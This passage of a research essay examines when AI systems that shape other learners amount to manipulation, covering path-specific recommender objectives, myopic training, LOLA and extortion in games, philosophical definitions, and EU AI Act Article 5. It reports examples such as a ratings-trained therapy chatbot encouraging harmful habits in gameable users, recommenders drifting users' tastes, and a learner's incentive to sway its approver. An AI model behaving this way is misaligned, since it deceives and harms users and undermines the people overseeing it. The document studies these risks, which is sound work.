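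In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. A standard agent barges the person into the water and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates every plan as though the person will stay put, so barging gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to the delicate state as it finds it. (One could simply penalize barging here, but the method is for cases where nobody can say what the penalties should be.)

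To use this objective, a designer must estimate what would have happened to Z under the default. The designer generally can't learn this from experiments when effects unfold over several steps, and so needs a simulator or a rough substitute, such as assuming that Z stays as it is. Even a poor estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent does.

#### The influence that remains

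Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on the same simulated recommender. They changed the score the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it measured how well each would have done if users had kept their initial tastes. A second version used the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, and a third used tastes that grew slightly stronger on their own. In 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' tastes, with almost no loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

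Tastes still drifted because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows a person the same few topics, so it changes them more, whether or not it gains by doing so. Context swapping therefore increased the drift in the end. It slowed learning, which reduced the drift at first, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate.

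The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions, but admit that stability is hard to prove. It could fail, they say, if the content that interests someone most would also radicalize them. A recommender that serves that person's interests would then radicalize them without any incentive to do so.

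One could instead reward the system for keeping people as they are, but it could then prevent them from changing their minds in response to good arguments, which, as Krueger and colleagues note, nobody wants. Carroll and others' penalized recommender had this problem.

Research on myopic training has continued. *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post by Shah of Google DeepMind, combines a myopic learner with feedback in the form of approval. An approver who thinks about consequences could supply the foresight that the learner lacks. But the learner then has a reason to influence the approver, and myopia may not prevent this, since the therapy chatbot learned to win approval with a single reply.

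### What the designer gains by lifting the restriction

Even if training preserves the restriction perfectly, whoever chose that training can choose differently. Demski raises this worry himself, asking whether someone could always do better with full agency. He also observes that if other players will know an agent's strategy and react to it, training the agent non-myopically should generally earn more in later rounds.

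The earlier cases support him, since switching from naive learning to LOLA improved a learner's results in both the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the duopoly. An owner who compares learning rules by their results will pick the shaping rule, even though a naive learner would never have discovered it on its own. The choice among rules is then also an outer loop, run by people instead of software.

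This can happen without anyone intending it. A company might try several recommenders for a month each and keep whichever got the most clicks. Even if each recommender learns only from the next click, the company is comparing clicks over the whole month, which favours any recommender that happens to make its users easier to please. Testing each one on different users wouldn't help, because each would still benefit from the changes it caused. Rotating users among the recommenders would spread that benefit across all of them, as context swapping does, but the news simulation gives reason to doubt that this would be enough.

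A designer is more tempted when more of the system's performance comes through the excluded channel. The agent that declines to barge earns 1 instead of 10. The path-specific recommender, by contrast, lost almost no accuracy, so its owner would have had little reason to object. The temptation also depends on the other learners, because a shaping rule gets its advantage from learners that respond to it without shaping back. The duopoly's owners lose that advantage once they all adopt such a rule.

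Outside rules can also affect which kind of learner a firm wants. Farquhar and colleagues give an asset's price as an example of a delicate state, because a trader who deliberately influences it may be breaking the law against market manipulation. A trading firm therefore has a reason to want a system that takes prices as given, even if a less restricted one would earn more.

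## When shaping another learner is manipulation

The legal definition of market manipulation differs between countries. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, report that the offence requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation in everyday life either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) separates two easily confused questions, how to identify manipulation and what makes it wrong when it is wrong.

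The cases so far suggest four possible tests for manipulation. The first is whether the agent optimizes through the other party's learning, and the second is whether the other party is unable to do the same in return. The third is the agent's incentive or intention. The fourth is whether the influence is hidden, gets around the other party's reasoning, or does harm. The table applies these tests to eight cases. It has no column for incentive because the agent stands to gain from the influence in all eight.

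| Case | Optimizes through the other's response | Other can answer in kind | Plans the influence | Hidden from the other | Effect on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firm | Yes | At a cost | Yes | No | Loses 700 |
| Forecaster that publishes 0 | Yes | No | Depends on how it learns | Until someone checks its record | Fewer petrol shortages, or a failed charity appeal |
| LOLA with a naive learner | Yes | No | One step ahead | Yes | Gains 0.45 a round |
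| Extortioner | Its designer did | Only by refusing | Its designer did | No | Gains 0.43 a round |
| Two LOLA agents | Yes | Yes | One step ahead | Partly | Gains in the prisoner's dilemma, loses in the duopoly |
| Selfish trustee | Yes | Only by not investing | In training | At first | Loses on late investments |
| Fair trustee | Yes | Only by not investing | In training | At first | Equal earnings, sometimes no gain |
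| Chatbot trained on ratings | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Encouragement in a harmful habit |

The numbers compare each outcome with what the other party would get if both sides took each other as fixed.

### Optimizing through another's learning

An agent that treats other agents as fixed has no reason to choose an action for its effect on them. An agent that can optimize through their responses usually does, if its payoff depends on what they do. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about power. A system whose outputs barely affect people gains little by trying to change them, while one that can influence them easily often has an incentive to. On this view, the decisive step is from a naive learner to LOLA, because LOLA optimizes through the other agent's response.

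But a good tutor also takes that step. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to put maths exercises in the order that teaches students most. Its purpose is to change what students believe, so it has to account for its effect on them. Few people would call this system manipulative, or the shaping agent that led its partner to hunt stag. Some researchers class all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would cover almost any AI system that deals with people.

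Manipulation also happens without this capacity. The chatbot trained on ratings had no model of how its users learn. A system can produce clickbait just by optimizing for the next click. A language model can even pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and internet text, without being rewarded for influencing anyone.

A defender could reply that the chatbot's training did the optimizing, since repeated updates kept whatever raised the ratings. That may be true, but it makes the capacity to shape much less attractive as a test, because a developer could no longer clear a system by checking that it has no model of how people learn. The reply also doesn't cover imitation. The capacity seems better understood as a risk factor, because it lets a system find kinds of influence that a naive learner would miss.

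### Unequal learners

Whether shaping is manipulation may depend on whether the other learner can shape back. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other in the prisoner's dilemma, neither gave in as a naive learner would, and they ended up cooperating. A naive learner lacks this defence, so how well it does depends on the shaper's objective.

People are usually in the naive learner's position when they face a trained system. Its developer can fit a model to hundreds of people and train the system against that model for as long as necessary, while each person has only a rough idea of how the system behaves and perhaps ten rounds to refine that idea. The two trustees differed only in their objectives, which the people playing had no say in.

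This answer has the advantage that researchers could measure the inequality, for example by comparing how well each side predicts the other's next move. They could also vary the strength of the shaping term in Advantage Alignment.

However, the argument is too optimistic about equally capable learners. It draws support from the finding that second-order LOLA earned less than ordinary LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that an arms race would soon stop. But in the duopoly, where the firms were equally capable, each firm kept gaining by shaping the other harder until neither made a profit.

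A more direct objection is that the weak often manipulate the strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions children who nag their parents and prisoners who have few other ways to resist. It also describes a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He has less power than either of them, yet both do what he wants. Conversely, teachers know far more than their pupils but don't manipulate them merely by teaching.

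If the relevant inequality concerns the particular influence, in that the man knows what he is doing and the officer doesn't, then that inequality is just covertness. This account still leaves out the nagging child, whose parents know exactly what is going on. Inequality seems to matter more for how far an influence can go before the other party can stop it.

### Incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. A diagram of what affects what can reveal these incentives. If a path leads from the system's actions to its reward through a person's beliefs or tastes, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs or tastes. Removing the path may prevent a lot of manipulation, so incentives are important to developers. But they don't define manipulation well, because they don't separate any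 of the cases in the table. A system may also fail to act on an incentive, or manipulate someone without having one.

Intent is a narrower criterion. By the paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a harmful reply that a chatbot tries once while exploring and never repeats. The chatbot that encouraged harmful habits in gameable users and gave everyone else sound advice was at least not behaving at random.

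Planning is harder to define. Hal Ashton proposes that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Zachary Kenton and others instead identify agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

The petrol forecaster shows that these tests can give different results. Suppose its forecast is now sealed in an envelope, and the chance of a shortage is 25% whatever it writes. A forecaster that simply retrains on past results gives 0.25 whether its forecast is sealed or published. One that had learned to publish 0 will learn to write 0.25 instead, because a false number can no longer calm drivers. This is true whether it had a model of how drivers respond or just kept a running average of its scores. Checking for a change of policy therefore detects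 both kinds of steering. Both showed drivers the same false number, but only the forecaster with a model could foresee its effect on them, so only that one meets Ashton's conditions.

Definitions of deception depend on intent too. A deceiver is broadly agreed to be someone who intends another to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, and Francis Ward and others have built formal accounts of AI deception on that idea. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also use true statements. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can manipulate you by telling you about real crashes.

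The best objection is that people can manipulate each other without meaning to. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, which seems to be their purpose, but she doesn't consciously intend this. Young children can also be manipulative before they can make elaborate plans.

Michael Klenk's account keeps the manipulator's attitude in the definition without requiring a plan. According to Klenk, a manipulator doesn't care whether the method of influence shows the other person a good reason to go along. This fits the chatbot well, since its training rewarded high ratings whether or not the replies contained good advice. But the account may fit too many systems, because training on ratings or clicks rewards influence regardless of reasons even when the result is harmless, so someone would still have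 to examine the influence itself.

### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and harm

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Defining manipulation as hidden influence gives sensible verdicts on several cases. The leading firm isn't manipulating anyone, because it acts in full view, but the chatbot is, because its users can't see that other people get better advice.

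But guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging are easy to notice, and people routinely call them manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival account in which manipulation can be pressure that falls short of coercion. Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma fits this account because the extorted player can know the extortioner's policy and still refuse, though refusing lowers its payoff by 0.43 a round.

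The leading firm also penalizes refusal, since its rival loses 100 by not cutting output. On Claudia Mills's account, this would not be manipulation, because she reserves the word for certain ways of altering a person's beliefs and desires, and excludes changes to the person's situation. Firm 1 changes only the market its rival faces. The shaping agent that picked up most of the "defect" coins likewise changed what was left on the grid. But the distinction is not very sharp, since someone who threatens to end a friendship changes the other person's options and also works on their feelings at least as directly as a liar does.

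Another proposal, that manipulation bypasses reason, does not easily account for influences that work through people's reasoning. The trustee's early repayments gave people a sensible reason to invest, which the selfish version then exploited. Massimo Renzo's account fits this case better, because on his view a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. Non-rational influence is also not always manipulative. For example, a graphic warning about smoking may give smokers no new information and still be unobjectionable.

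These accounts are about people and may not apply to simple learners. A policy with five parameters has no awareness, so a shaper cannot hide anything from it. When researchers say that a shaper manipulates such a learner, they may mean it only in the sense that a scientist manipulates a variable.

Harm seems neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man uses a manipulative tactic to keep a woman from returning to an abusive partner. The tactic may be justified, but helping her some other way would have been better, which suggests that being manipulative counts against the tactic even though she benefits. The altered explanations that improved people's accuracy are a similar case. The leading firm harms its rival, costing it 700, without manipulating it in any ordinary sense.

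These accounts face a difficulty because no single feature covers both trickery and pressure. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Some philosophers reply that no single feature unites them. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or concealing something, that a case can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Her advice is probably the most useful for the cases in the table, since they combine the features in so many ways.

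### What Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits

The law has to draw a line anyway. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first draft of the prohibition covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break Article 5(1)(a) into conditions that must all hold:

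- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the aim or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

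Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Nobody has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission explicitly includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them into dangerous exercise. The therapy chatbot that encouraged harmful habits would be a strong candidate if it had real users. However, the guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions.

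The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the other cases. Losing a few cents to a trustee would not qualify, and the petrol forecaster deceives people but spares them shortages. The forecaster that selects a 90% chance of a bank run is harder to classify. It does serious harm, but the number it publishes is accurate, so it would be difficult to show that it impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

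A chatbot that targets 2% of its users raises a different problem, because the usual test considers an average member of the affected group. The European Commission allows the test to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised. Article 5(1)(b) gives extra protection to people vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. It does not require the system to impair their ability to make an informed decision, since they may already be less able to protect themselves. This provision takes inequality into account only for the listed groups. Loneliness is not on the list, although exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

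### Teaching, open incentives and disclosure

Teachers and employers also work through what other people learn. What seems to separate a bonus from the chatbot's flattery is that a bonus doesn't depend on ignorance. Workers have to know about it for it to work, just as the leading firm gains only if its rival can see its output. A tutoring system should teach equally well after students learn how it orders their exercises, and they can ask for its help or stop using it. (Being a teacher is no guarantee, of course. A teacher could also trick a student into taking a useful class.)

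This suggests an experiment in which people are told about the influence and researchers measure how much of its effect remains. If people knew that the selfish trustee would cut its repayments and return nothing in the last round, they would have good reason to stop investing before the cut. If they knew that the fair trustee would split the money equally, they would do best to send all 20 units, since each side would then end the round with 30. Based on these payoffs, disclosure should have opposite effects on investment in the two trustees, even though they look alike in the early rounds. The original experiment had no disclosure condition, so this remains a prediction.

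The forecaster that always publishes 0 would presumably lose its influence once drivers knew it did this. Whether the chatbot would lose its influence too is harder to guess, because people may enjoy praise even when they know why they are getting it.

Disclosure can't settle every case, because pressure can still work on people who know about it. Extortion worked best on people who knew they were playing a computer and had 500 rounds to adapt. The European Commission likewise says that its prohibition covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, and that disclosure may not be enough to stop a deceptive chatbot from distorting behaviour. If an effect persists after disclosure, either nothing important was hidden or knowing what was hidden doesn't help people resist.

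To tell these apart, one could ask people whether they want the influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking beforehand, for example, how much time someone would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The first question is more informative, because once the system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will approve of what it did. Platforms also have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers.

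### Three measurements and a choice of baseline

Researchers could then report three numbers for each case:

shaper's gain = V₁ with shaping − V₁ at the baseline

other party's loss = V₂ at the baseline − V₂ with shaping

survival = effect after disclosure / effect before disclosure

Whether the influenced party gains or loses depends on the baseline. The next table compares its outcome with three baselines and marks gains with a plus sign. The first baseline is the outcome when each side takes the other as fixed. The second is what the influenced party could have guaranteed itself, and the third is the best outcome that treats both sides equally.

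| Influenced party | Gets | Both take the other as fixed | Own guarantee | Best equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner with LOLA | −1.54 | +0.45 | +0.46 | −0.54 |
| Extorted player | −1.57 | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.57 |
| Following firm | 900 | −700 | +900 | −900 |
| Person who sends the fair trustee 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

None of these parties has lost anything relative to what it could have guaranteed itself, because the following firm could have faced a rival that flooded the market and drove the price to zero. All of them have lost relative to the best equal outcome. By either baseline, the learner that LOLA teaches to cooperate ends up almost exactly where the extorted player does. But LOLA gains about 1.6 times as much as its partner, while the extortioner gains three times as much as the player it extorts. This comparison is rough because the two games weight later rounds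 slightly differently. Anyone who wants to praise LOLA and condemn extortion therefore has to point to how they divide the gains.

A world without the shaper is a poor baseline because it makes all competition look harmful. If firm 1 didn't exist, firm 2 would have a monopoly and earn 3600. Compared with that, the leading firm costs it 2700, but even an ordinary naive competitor would cost it 2000.

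It isn't even clear what the absence of a recommender would mean. Carroll and colleagues list a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as possibilities. They also ask what to do if people would have become more polarised without the system, since keeping them moderate would then count as a departure from their natural path. Using people's initial state as the baseline has the opposite fault, because it counts every change as harm, including what they learn from reading the news. The test in Article 5 is whether people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so whoever applies it must also choose a baseline.

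Even with an agreed baseline, these numbers can leave out the people who lose most. When two pricing algorithms teach each other to restrict output, both firms gain and only their customers lose. The arrangement works just as well if each side knows exactly what the other is doing.
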